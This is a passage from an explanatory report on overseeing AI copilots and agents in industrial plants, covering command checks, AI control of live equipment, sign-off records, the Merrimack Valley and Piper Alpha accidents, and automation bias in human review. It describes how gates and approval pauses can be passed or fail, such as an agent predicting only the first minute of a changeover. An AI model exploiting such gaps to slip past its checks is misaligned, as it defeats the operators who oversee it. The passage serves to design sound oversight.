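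The plant profile also sets how far ahead the consequences gate checks, so an agent can't pass by predicting only the first minute of a changeover when the boiler's water would run low in the third minute.

An action can be acceptable even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. If the agent blames a misaligned shaft for pump A's vibration but recommends only a hand-held reading, the proposal could pass, because it is safe under either diagnosis. Misra and colleagues treat verifying, holding and handing a decision to a person as proper actions. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a dangerous action, which a test of diagnosis alone would miss.

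The first release covers two processes, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. It provides a way to test agents but does not yet report scores for any model. Its verdicts also depend on the quality of the profile. If an engineer left pump B's inlet valve out of the profile, the gates could accept a changeover with that valve closed.

### Fixed rules in front of laboratory hardware

The trapped-ion experiment, the coating machine and APEXA are research systems, not power plants, and their errors mostly threaten samples, instruments and experiment time. But they provide some of the few published counts of what fixed rules allowed and blocked.

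| System | What the rules examine | Refusals on record | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped-ion filter, Wang and colleagues | Each operation in a simulated run, against limits for each device | Every intended action beyond a set limit | None of 631 programs |
| Coating machine, Penkov and colleagues | Access tier, recipe, interlocks | Three uploads in local mode | Recipes with certain characters in comments; no rate given |
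| APEXA, Tripathi and colleagues | Five limits on motor commands | Every unsafe command in 200 simulated trials | No figure |

In a test on a trapped-ion system at the University of Maryland, the filter accepted all 631 programs. Penkov and colleagues quote this result, but it doesn't describe their coating machine. The test used real control hardware but no feedback from trapped ions, so it doesn't show that the experiments would have worked. The true rate of false refusals could still be up to 0.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that made 200 requests a day would get about one false refusal a day.

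Wang and colleagues attribute the result to fixed rules with no language model in the decision. But the result reflects well-chosen limits as much as the method, because fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a limit that is too narrow will consistently block sound requests.

It also covers only a limited kind of program. The simulator always returns a light reading of zero, so when a program reacts to a measurement, the filter checks only one of the possible paths. It rejects such programs when it detects them. Many plant procedures react to measurements, such as "if the pressure drops below the limit, close the valve". A similar filter at the station would need a simulator that explores several paths, or it would have to send those procedures to a person.

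Another weakness is that the filter stores the programs it has accepted and lets identical copies through without a new simulation. If the operators tighten a limit, they have to cancel the stored approvals by hand. If an engineer at the station lowered pump B's maximum test speed to 1,400 rpm after a repair, an earlier approval for 1,500 rpm would still be valid until somebody deleted it.

The agent should be completely unable to control some equipment. For example, it has no interface to the oven that supplies atoms to the ion trap. This is safer than a rule against using the oven, because a rule can contain a mistake. Likewise, the coating machine's control computer can read the state of the vacuum system but can't command it.

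On that machine, the software that checks recipes refused valid ones because it mistook certain punctuation in comments for commands. It also did not check the names of power-supply settings, so a recipe with a wrong name passed and then stopped when the machine tried to run it. The lead author, Oleksiy Penkov, owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution about his favourable findings, though the paper lists 16 defects.

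### Permitted commands and failed results

The coating machine once ran an entire recipe with an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass. No sensor checked for the glass, and every command was within its limits.

Inaccurate calibration records caused a less obvious failure. The agent used them to calculate how long to deposit each layer, and its recipe passed the checks without a warning. The repeating pairs of layers in the first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, because carbon was building up 30% faster than the records indicated. The researchers also found that the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration. A recipe that was correct according to the configuration would have released the wrong gas, and no rule could have detected the error.

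Rules of this kind protect the machine but don't account for what the process is meant to achieve. Wang and colleagues deliberately limit their filter to hardware protection, since a program can respect every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. Similarly, the ten-minute test run of pump B at 1,500 rpm satisfies every rule, but if the boiler needs 2,900 rpm at full load, the run doesn't show that pump B can replace pump A.

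Engineers can write some knowledge of the process into the rules. APEXA rejected two calibrations that implied physically impossible positions for the detector. The station could require a test speed of at least 2,700 rpm before anyone recorded pump B as fit for duty. Such rules catch only failures that somebody has anticipated. Tripathi and colleagues note that some data-fitting software can report success while returning roughly the value it started with, and a rule that checks only whether the fit finished would accept that result.

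People measured the mirrors with X-rays and found the coating errors. The agent could not alter these measurements. After receiving the first set, it corrected its recipe and the thickness error fell from 20% to 2.3%, then to 0.8% after another correction. The equivalent for pump A is a vibration reading that a technician takes after the repair and enters herself.

### AI that changes settings in live plants

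Some industrial sites already let AI adjust equipment continuously. Google, an early example, reported in 2016 that recommendations from a model by its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by up to 40%. In 2018 it announced that the AI system was controlling cooling equipment directly. By Google's account, the system chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system verified them before applying them. Operators could leave AI control at any time. Google also restricted the AI system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and reported average energy savings of about 30%.

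The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa has taken a similar approach to chemical plants. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary that nobody read before publication, describes a trial at a Japanese chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. For 35 days in early 2022, the AI system controlled two valves on a distillation column. The company formally adopted it in 2023 and used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than under manual control. A conventional automatic controller might also have saved steam, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from AI.

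A system that controls two valves is far easier to check than an agent with dozens of tools. Each output is a number between closed and open, and a fixed limit can cover the whole range. But a 35-day trial is too short to tell us much about rare accidents. Even with no incidents, it would rule out only rates above about 31 a year (at 95% confidence), so the plant's safety has to depend on its other protection.

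At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's AI agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit uses steam and amine, a chemical that absorbs the gases. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, engineers first trained and tested the agents on a detailed simulator, then introduced them one part of the unit at a time. They connected the agents to the existing control system and left its safety and interlock functions intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators report fewer manual interventions.

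These results come from companies that built, bought or run the systems, and they measure savings, not accidents prevented or caused. Both Google and Fadhili kept a conventional control system beneath the AI. The Fadhili article describes the interlocks but not how an operator could take over, and the ENEOS Materials summary gives details of neither. A buyer would need to know both, along with the limits on each valve and how often operators at existing sites have switched the AI off.

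On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa released a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control as a standard function, Le Fil IA reports. The AI runs inside the controller that regulates the process, and operators monitor it on their usual screens like any other control loop. Because the AI is already on the plant side, a one-way link to the business network does not limit it, and its commands need not pass through an outside command check. The plant therefore has to set the limits in the controller and keep the interlocks in separate equipment.

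## What a supervisor's sign-off certifies

A command check can hold a request until somebody confirms it, but the confirmation doesn't show what that person examined or took responsibility for. Repairing pump A can involve four separate approvals, which plants often treat as one because the same few people give them, sometimes on the same screen.

### Four approvals for one repair

| Approval | Question | Who gives it | Evidence | What the copilot may prepare |
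|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work order | Should the crew do this job? | Maintenance supervisor | Vibration trend, hand-held reading, condition of pump B | Draft order, summary of past repairs |
| Permit to work | Can the crew do it safely now? | Permit issuer | Inspection of the job site, other open permits, completed isolations | List of hazards and conflicting jobs |
| Isolation, or lockout | Is the energy gone? | Person who applies the locks, and the technician who tests | Locks in place, no voltage at the motor, no pressure in the casing | List of breakers and valves |
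| Change to the plant | Is the new state safe? | Engineer responsible for the equipment affected | Drawings, calculations, comments from every department that relies on the equipment | Search for anything that depends on the altered part |

Replacing the bearing with an identical one needs the first three approvals. A different type of bearing, a new pipe or a higher trip limit also needs the fourth.

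None of these approvals implies another. A supervisor can correctly judge that a bearing needs replacing without knowing whether the outlet valve is shut, and workers can apply every lock correctly for a job that is unnecessary. Some organisations separate these approvals in their rules. *Management of Pressure Systems Safety* (Launt, 2023), written for a Scottish health board, treats the statement of isolation, the safety locks and the permit to work as separate items.

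The approvals also last for different lengths of time. Approval of the work order holds until the evidence changes, for example when a hand-held meter reads 2.1. A permit might last one shift. A test for voltage is valid only at the moment of the test, so the lock has to stay on afterwards. Approval of a change has to hold as long as the plant stays in its new state, which may be decades.

A copilot can do more to prepare the first and last approvals, which depend largely on documents, than the permit and the isolation, which depend on what somebody finds at the pump. Electronic locks and pressure gauges could send some of that evidence to the copilot, and it might notice a missing lock sooner than a person would. But a gauge can stick at zero, and the technician about to open the casing has the strongest reason to test for pressure herself. CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible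 for functional safety, so a named person has to be able to refuse the job and answer for the decision.

### Merrimack Valley: sensing lines on a dead main

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered low-pressure mains in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, causing fires and explosions that killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The accident did not involve AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account in 2019.

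Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Fourteen regulator stations fed the network and reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Each station had a working regulator and a backup in series. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line and opened further if the pressure fell.

At the Winthrop Avenue station, both sensing lines were still attached to the old iron main. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew about half a mile away disconnected the old main from the new one by closing the valves between them. The old main no longer received gas, so its pressure dropped. Both regulators opened to restore it, but the extra gas flowed into the new main and the rest of the network, where it could not raise the pressure in the sensing lines. The regulators kept opening as far as they could.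 In tests after the accident, the regulators worked as designed.

The crew followed its instructions exactly and isolated the old main properly, but that isolation set off the accident. The approval of the change was unsound because the work package contained no step for moving the sensing lines.

Three engineering managers had to sign off on the project, and all three told investigators that their review did not evaluate each step. The director expected the field engineer and the engineer's supervisor to make sure the package was safe. The supervisor did not go through every step of every project either. The field engineer had about a year's experience when he got the assignment.

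A separate review was meant to catch conflicts and omissions before construction. Staff signed it in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017, but the only record of the third review is a new set of signatures on the second review's form. The form had an optional signature line for the department that maintained the regulators, and nobody from that department signed. The construction leader signed all three times. Between the first two reviews, he emailed the department that the lines would eventually have to move, but no work order followed.

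The company already knew from a 2015 notice that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open and might cause a catastrophe. But the notice required staff to consult the regulator department only about digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. A rule for any job that could affect the sensing lines would have covered this one.

NTSB concluded that the review process was not robust enough, and that review by every department, together with a licensed professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. An engineer who seals a plan must be in "responsible charge", with real control over the engineering decisions. Massachusetts had exempted utilities from this requirement. Within two months of NTSB's recommendation, the state ended the exemption for gas work that could endanger the public. NTSB also urged 34 other states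 to remove their exemptions.

A licence alone would not have been enough. The field engineer's supervisor and the director both held licences and had to sign off the project, but neither was in responsible charge. The parent company, NiSource, now requires a seal for complex projects, such as those with more than two connections to existing pipes, a temporary bypass or a change in system pressure. Standard jobs remain exempt, partly because requiring seals for them too would have delayed the reform.

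A copilot that drafted the package from the company's digital map and station drawings would have repeated the omission, because neither showed the sensing lines. Six of the ten kinds of record NiSource listed did contain information about the lines, but these included old maps and books in technicians' vehicles. A copilot with access to the construction leader's email might have flagged that nobody had planned the job. If it lacked that access, the approver would have had to ask the regulator department what else depended on the old main.

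### Piper Alpha: two permits on one pump

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* condenses the official inquiry report by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. One normally ran while the other was on standby, like the feed pumps at the invented station. According to *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the crew had isolated one pump for work on its drive coupling. Under a separate permit, fitters had removed the pump's relief valve, which protected it from excess pressure. They almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange, but nobody tested it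 for leaks.

At about 9:45 p.m. the running pump tripped, and the operators turned to the pump under maintenance. Condensate escaped at the flange and ignited.

Control room staff knew about the pump repair but not about the missing valve, according to an IChemE (2018) article on the permit system. The valve crew had suspended its permit for the night and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. Looking at the pump would not have revealed the problem either, because the relief valves were elsewhere on the platform, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety*.

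Poor use of permits was routine on the platform. AIChE (2013) reports that signatures and gas test results were often missing, and that supervisors often left permits on the control room desk instead of handing them back in person. Operations staff often suspended or closed a permit without inspecting the site. In The Chemical Engineer, Cullen attributes the operators' ignorance to poor communication at shift handover and flaws in the permit procedure. Nine months earlier, a rigger had died during a lifting job that lacked the necessary extra permit, and the investigation had not examined whether handovers were adequate. Vielvoye (1990) reports Cullen's finding that the operating company took the absence of reported problems as proof that its permit system worked.

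Each permit covered a separate job, and neither certified that the pump was fit to run. Fitting the flange was also a temporary change to the plant, safe only while the pump was not running. Locking the pump's motor until both permits were closed would have prevented anyone from starting it after only one job was finished.

The same mistake could happen at the invented station if pump B tripped at night while pump A was out of service. The operator might find that the bearing job had not started and remove the lock, unaware that another crew had taken a valve off the outlet pipe. A copilot could list every open or suspended permit before pump A is started, but a search for "pump A" would miss a permit filed under the valve's number. The software needs a record of which valves and pipes belong to each pump, and the operator still has to ask the crews or inspect the pipework.

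### Before, after or on a warning sign

A plant can require an authorised person to approve an action before the job proceeds, or it can let the job proceed and have someone review it afterwards within a set time. It can also use escalation, where the software proceeds by itself but stops and calls a person if a defined warning sign appears.

Approval before action is the strictest arrangement, but it works only if the approver is available and has time to read the request. At a US National Academies workshop, the Piper Alpha survivor Steve Rae recalled going to the control room for a signature on an electrical isolation permit and finding nobody there. He waited, but a crew in a hurry might proceed without the signature. An unanswered request should therefore expire and never count as approval. The plant also has to test that the software waits for approval, because Khan (2026) found in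 *Stop Means Stop* that approval pauses in agent software do not always hold back other actions.

Requiring supervisors to approve everything in advance would weaken their sign-off. If a draft order has 40 details and each takes half a minute to check, reviewing one order takes 20 minutes. A supervisor with 18 orders a day would need six hours and would probably start to skim.

Review afterwards prevents lasting harm only if

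time until review + time to undo the action < time until the harm is permanent.

Suppose the agent orders the wrong bearing, the supplier accepts cancellations for 48 hours, and cancelling takes an hour. A daily review is soon enough, because the order can be found and cancelled within 25 hours. A weekly review could come after the cancellation window has closed.

Escalation depends on the warning sign and on what the person can do about it. In the Merrimack Valley, the network's pressure began to rise at 3:57 p.m., and a monitoring centre in Ohio received the first alarm at 4:04. Staff there could read pressures but not operate the network remotely. A technician reached the Winthrop Avenue station at about 4:30, when buildings were already burning, and shut down the regulators. The NTSB recommended continuous pressure monitoring during such work, with the means to shut the system down immediately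 already in place at critical points.

The choice between these arrangements can follow a simple rule based on severity, reversibility and time:

1. If a likely error could injure someone, disable a safeguard or stop the boiler, a person approves the action first.
2. If an error would only cost money, a review afterwards is enough, provided that it comes in time to undo the action. Otherwise a person approves first.
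3. If an error would cost almost nothing, the agent may proceed and escalate on a warning sign. Somebody still checks a sample.
4. If a dangerous situation leaves no time for approval, the plant relies on an interlock or on a procedure that engineers have already approved.

### Five jobs on the feed pump

The costs and limits in the table are invented.

| Job | Worst likely error | Can the plant undo it? | Time available | Who decides |
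|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a spare bearing | €2,000 spent on the wrong part | Yes, for 48 hours | Days | The agent orders, and the planner reviews orders daily |
| Take a hand-held vibration reading | A reading from the wrong pump | Yes, by repeating it | Days | The agent issues the job and escalates if the reading differs from the fixed sensor by more than 0.5 |
| Replace the bearing | A crew opens a pump that is live or under pressure | No | Three weeks | The supervisor approves the order, and the permit and isolation follow |
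| Change over to pump B as vibration climbs quickly | The boiler loses its water supply | Not in time | Minutes | The operator starts a tested sequence, and the trip acts if vibration reaches 7.5 first |
| Bypass the vibration trip | The pump breaks up while running | No | Days, if planned | The engineer responsible for the trip approves first and sets an end time |

In the second job, the warning sign also reveals a wrong pump number, because pump B is idle and would read close to zero, while pump A's fixed sensor shows 3.3.

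Ordering a bearing is low-risk only while the usual type is in stock. If the agent orders a different type instead, fitting it would change the plant, so an engineer has to approve the substitute before anyone fits it.

A request to bypass a trip is hardest to refuse when time is short. Suppose pump A keeps tripping at night, pump B is dismantled, the boiler needs water, and an operator argues that only a bypass will keep the station running. The repeated trips may be caused by a failing bearing, and engineers have planned for a boiler shutdown. The trip therefore stays in service if the responsible engineer can't be reached.

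### Screening condition reports at nuclear plants

The rule is harder to apply when a plant receives thousands of reports and nobody knows in advance which ones are serious. At a US nuclear plant, workers file a condition report, the issue ticket mentioned earlier, for anything from a broken lamp to a failed safety pump. Staff then screen each report to decide how serious the problem is and who should deal with it. Fox claims that almost every US nuclear utility uses AI in this work, but this does not show how many reports the software files without a person reading them.

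Filing a report as routine is also a decision about work, because it can mean that nobody considers an urgent repair. In a typical design, a model proposes a category for each report and gives a confidence score. The software files reports that score above a set threshold and escalates the rest to people.

Suppose an invented plant receives 6,000 reports a year, of which 120 are significant.

| Confidence needed for automatic filing | Reports filed by software | Reports people read | Significant reports filed as routine |
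|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,800 | 1,200 | 20 |
| 95% | 4,200 | 1,800 | 10 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4 |

At the 95% setting, 10 of the 4,200 automatic decisions miss a significant problem. That is an error rate of only 0.24%, but those ten are 8% of all significant reports, and no person reads them. Raising the threshold to 99% would recover six of them but require people to read 1,200 more reports. That is 200 reports for each one recovered, or about 17 hours of work at five minutes a report, which is worthwhile if one of the six concerns a failing safety pump.

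The confidence score estimates how likely the model's category is to be correct, not how much harm a mistake would do. A report that pump A "sounds rougher than usual" may score 97% as routine because most earlier reports about noise were routine. Scores can also be too high, which staff can check by taking all the reports with scores near 95% and working out what percentage the model classified correctly. If it is 85%, the threshold lets through 15 errors in every 100 reports at that score, three times as many as the score implies.

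Plants can also audit a random sample of the automatically filed reports, but a small sample is weak evidence. If reviewers read 200 of the 4,200 reports, they have a 61% chance of seeing none of the ten misfiled ones. Finding no errors in those 200 would be consistent with up to about 60 misfiled reports (at 95% confidence), half of all the significant ones. Reviewers would have to read nearly 1,100 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

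The plant can check more efficiently by running the software on old reports that people judged significant and that were not in its training data. If the software files 10 of 120 as routine, its miss rate is probably between 5% and 15%. This test can't reveal problems that people also missed, so the plant should also trace later equipment failures back to earlier reports.

The best protection is to apply the severity rule before the confidence score. The plant could send people every report that mentions safety equipment, an injury or a repeated fault, whatever its score. Suppose this sends them 900 of the 4,200 reports, including eight of the ten misfiled ones. People would then read 2,700 reports and miss two significant ones, both fewer than with the 99% threshold. The repeated-fault condition matters because a fault may look harmless in any single report, as it did each time the gauge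 at Buncefield stuck.

Supporters of automatic filing can reasonably reply that people who read 16 reports a day also misjudge some, and might misjudge fewer if they read only seven. If staff would miss more than two of the 120 when reading every report, automatic filing could be safer. The plant can find out by having staff and the software sort the same past reports. Until then, the software should propose categories and people should confirm them.

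Whoever sets the threshold approves thousands of decisions in advance, so the manager responsible for the screening process should sign off on it and treat any change to it as a change to the plant's procedures. A supplier should not be able to lower the threshold in an update.

### The contents of a sign-off record

A signature with a date shows who signed, but not what they approved. For pump A's work order, the record could look like this:

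| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of approval | Work order only, not the permit, isolation or any change |
| Exact item | Order for pump A's bearing, version 3 |
| Approver | Name, role and authority to approve this kind of job |
| Time and expiry | 09:40 on Monday, valid for 21 days |
| Evidence examined | Twenty-day vibration trend, hand-held reading of 3.3 |
| Checked in person | Bearing listened to at the pump, spare seen in the store |
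| Accepted from others | Condition of pump B, as reported by the operations supervisor |
| The copilot's part | Its original draft, the model version, the data it used and what the approver altered |
| Departments consulted | Operations agreed, and the electrical department had no comment |
| Conditions | Pump B must pass a test run first |
| Closure | Who tested pump A after the repair and declared it fit to run |

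Software can fill in most of these entries. CISA advises plants to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, which covers much of the copilot's part of the record. But the entry for what the approver checked in person must start empty, and only the approver should be able to complete it. AIChE likewise tells permit signers, "if you are going to sign the permit, check it yourself." If the copilot filled in this entry, the record would show the same careful inspection whether or not anyone had gone to the pump.

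The entry for departments consulted would have exposed a gap in the Merrimack Valley, where the regulator department's signature was optional. Anyone who leaves a department blank should therefore have to explain why, for example because the job can't affect that department's equipment. The closure entry addresses the gap on Piper Alpha by keeping the pump out of service until somebody has confirmed that every job on it is finished.

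A sign-off covers only one exact version of an order, like the approval of an agent's request. If the copilot adds a valve to version 3, the supervisor has to approve the order again. For automatically filed condition reports, the record should name the manager who approved the threshold and state the score and threshold in force that day. If a report later proves significant, investigators can tell whether the model was overconfident or the manager approved too low a threshold.

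## Whether supervisors catch wrong recommendations

A sign-off record can show what a supervisor examined before approving an order, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. Plants that use copilots rely on supervisors to notice such mistakes. According to CISA, human oversight helps detect and correct AI errors.

A supervisor's approval makes the copilot safe only if she sees the relevant facts, judges them independently of the copilot, has enough time, and can refuse without being penalized.

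### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a new bearing when the shaft is misaligned. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. As with neglected repairs, approval does not protect against omission errors.

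According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the machine's judgement is better than their own. The strength of this tendency appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a plant can influence it.

Loss of skill is the decline in a person's ability to do a job that automation now does for her. After three years of accepting the copilot's isolation lists, a planner may no longer be able to write one from the drawings, in which case she can't check one either. Automation bias can affect an expert on the first day, but loss of skill takes months or years, so an hour-long experiment can't detect it. CISA describes loss of skill as a risk but gives no measurements.

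### Facts the supervisor does not see

Suppose the copilot reports that pump B is available but leaves out an operators' log entry showing that pump B needed two attempts to start last week. The supervisor then approves the repair of pump A, and reading the summary more carefully would not reveal the omission. The managers who approved the Merrimack Valley gas main project had a similar problem, because their work package contained no step for moving the sensing lines.

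Showing the raw data alongside the recommendation gives the supervisor a chance to notice the failed start, but she may still follow the recommendation. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

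Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions made performance more than 100% worse, even when the notes beside them did not support them. Each prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which the researcher Mike Rayo said "swept everything else away". A large red "replace bearing" above pump A's vibration trend could have the same effect, so the screen's design matters as well as its data.

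### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Other experiments have directly tested whether people can judge independently of a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a decision aid recommended one of two manoeuvres, and some participants had a display that made the aid more transparent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations in ordinary language.

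The experiment closest to plant work took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked each factory worker to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects. An AI system gave every board a quality score, and in one of the two conditions workers also saw a heatmap that marked the suspicious area. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards approved.

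| Experiment | With right advice | With wrong advice | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 80% to 82% of images rated correctly | 20% for the least experienced, 46% for the most | No figure |
| Manoeuvres, in *Transparent systems, opaque results* | 75% followed it | 57% followed it | No significant difference |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No figure | 40.0% overrode it | 37.7% overrode it with explanations, not a significant difference |
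| Nursing, by Ohio State University | Performance 50% to 60% better | Over 100% worse at the extreme | Very little |
| Circuit boards, by Senoner and colleagues | 88.6% balanced accuracy over all boards | Included in the 88.6% | 96.3% with heatmaps |

The radiologists were experts doing a familiar kind of task. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Supervisors could trust a copilot that has performed well for a year more than the radiologists trusted the AI after ten correct suggestions. However, the AI product was simulated, and few plants would keep a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

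Other studies found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts automation bias among pathologists at about 7%. The pathologists were reluctant to accept AI output that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right.

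The participants may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. Studies of experts doing work that matched their jobs found weaker automation bias or none. These results are the best argument that a maintenance supervisor can judge independently, but the radiologists show that expertise alone doesn't guarantee it.

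None of these percentages can be used as an estimate for work orders. Having days to decide and being able to walk to the pump should help a supervisor. But she has to check 40 details instead of one image, and a valve left out of the work order is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Direct evidence from power plants is scarce. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. Their own experiments, which compare students with laboratory employees, were still under way.

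### Explanations people can check

Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, but in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations did not help people override wrong advice. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows the worker where on the board to look for the defect, while a paragraph of reasoning gives her more text to believe or doubt. For pump A, a chart that marks where vibration began to rise is closer to a heatmap than a written explanation of bearing wear is.

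Experts can also approve of an explanation when the model behind it has a serious weakness. De Silva and colleagues asked five experts to rate 27 explanations of maintenance advice by the model Mistral-Large. The ratings were mostly favourable, although the researchers had found that the model failed when they inverted the conditions in a question. Experts' approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the readings. The experts rated only answers to the original questions, so the study doesn't show that they would have missed the failures. For pumps and boilers, the experts also disagreed, partly about how much detail an explanation needed.

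CISA advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. It also acknowledges that current explanation tools are intended for developers, and that it is an open question whether they are adequate for OT.

### Time and alarm load

Control-room engineers set limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation.

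| Load on one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| One alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day | Very likely acceptable |
| Two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day | About the most that is manageable |
| One every two minutes | Probably too demanding |
| More than ten in ten minutes | An alarm flood |

A copilot's false alarms can use up much of the 150 alarms a day that an operator can comfortably handle. The model that checks 500 machines once a day produces two or three false alarms a day. If it checked them every hour with the same false-alarm rate, it would produce 60, or 40% of the operator's limit. Daily averages also hide bursts, and an operator who can manage 150 alarms spread over a day cannot manage that many in the hour after a trip.

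AI support may help least during such a burst. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87 of them. Four groups had different kinds of support. The group with the most advanced support had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and listed the steps to recover.

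In two simpler scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same screens but no AI. In the third, a temperature control failure with an alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on the other measures. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Prioritizing the alarms reduced errors in that scenario, so a plant with frequent alarm floods should prioritize its alarms before it adds an AI adviser. The experiment varied the kind of support, not whether the advice was correct, so it doesn't measure how often operators catch a wrong recommendation.

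An operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes has ten minutes for each. A supervisor needs about 20 minutes to review a draft order, so if orders arrived at the same rate, she would have half the time she needs.

A short check can be enough when the evidence is easy to see. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there were few cases and the errors may have become more severe. The Siemens workers had about ten seconds for each image, but an image of a circuit board contains everything a worker needs to see the defect. The missing valve on pump A, however, appears only on a drawing that the supervisor has to find and compare with the order.

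### Freedom to refuse

When a supervisor refuses an order, people see the delay but not any accident the refusal prevents. If she refuses every order that has a 20% chance of being dangerous, about four in five of her refusals will delay a sound job, but refusing is still the right choice if the fifth order could kill a technician. A manager who counts delays will think she is usually wrong, and she may learn to approve such orders.

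Experiments reveal little about production pressure because participants don't have to explain a stopped job to a production manager. However, *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Judging supervisors mainly by the number of jobs completed may increase it.

The strongest reply to this concern is that many companies already give every worker the right to stop unsafe work. But a written right protects the crew only if people use it, so the plant needs to know how many orders the supervisor refuses and what happens to her afterwards.

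### From two missed orders to twelve

If the copilot drafts 200 orders a month and 5% of them contain a dangerous mistake, ten drafts are dangerous. A supervisor who catches 80% of those stops eight, and two reach the permit issuer.

The station then extends the copilot to more machines, and the number of drafts rises to 600. At the same error rate, 30 are dangerous. The supervisor now has a third of the time for each draft and catches only 60% of the dangerous ones, so she stops 18 and misses 12.

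When the supervisor's workload rose from 200 orders a month to 600, the number of mistakes she missed rose from two to 12. She would have missed six if she had still caught 80%, so the other six are due to less careful review. More effort can't solve this, because at 20 minutes per order, reviewing 600 orders takes 200 hours a month, up from 67 hours for 200 orders and more than a full-time job.

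A better copilot could compensate. If only 1% of the 600 drafts were dangerous and the supervisor still caught 60%, 2.4 a month would get through. But she might read less carefully when mistakes are rare, and if she caught only 30%, 4.2 would get through.

### A second reader of the same summary

At 200 orders a month, the first supervisor misses 24 dangerous drafts a year. Adding a second reviewer seems an easy way to catch most of these. If that reviewer independently caught 80% of them, about five a year would remain.

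Suppose both supervisors read the same AI summary, and in 18 of the 24 cases the summary leaves out the fact that would reveal the mistake. The second supervisor can catch the mistake only in the other six. If she catches 80% of those, about 19 dangerous orders still get through, almost four times as many as with an independent check. For her check to be independent, she needs a different source, such as the valve drawing or a visit to the pump.

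Two people can also share the same trust in a machine. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. A first signature may weaken the second review if the second reviewer takes it as proof that somebody has checked the details.

### Ways to improve review

Raw data shown beside the recommendation should be quick for the supervisor to check. The heatmap result supports this, while the nursing experiment shows that extra information can fail to help if the recommendation dominates the screen. The station could show the vibration trend and pump B's last three starts at the top, with the proposed repair below them in ordinary type.

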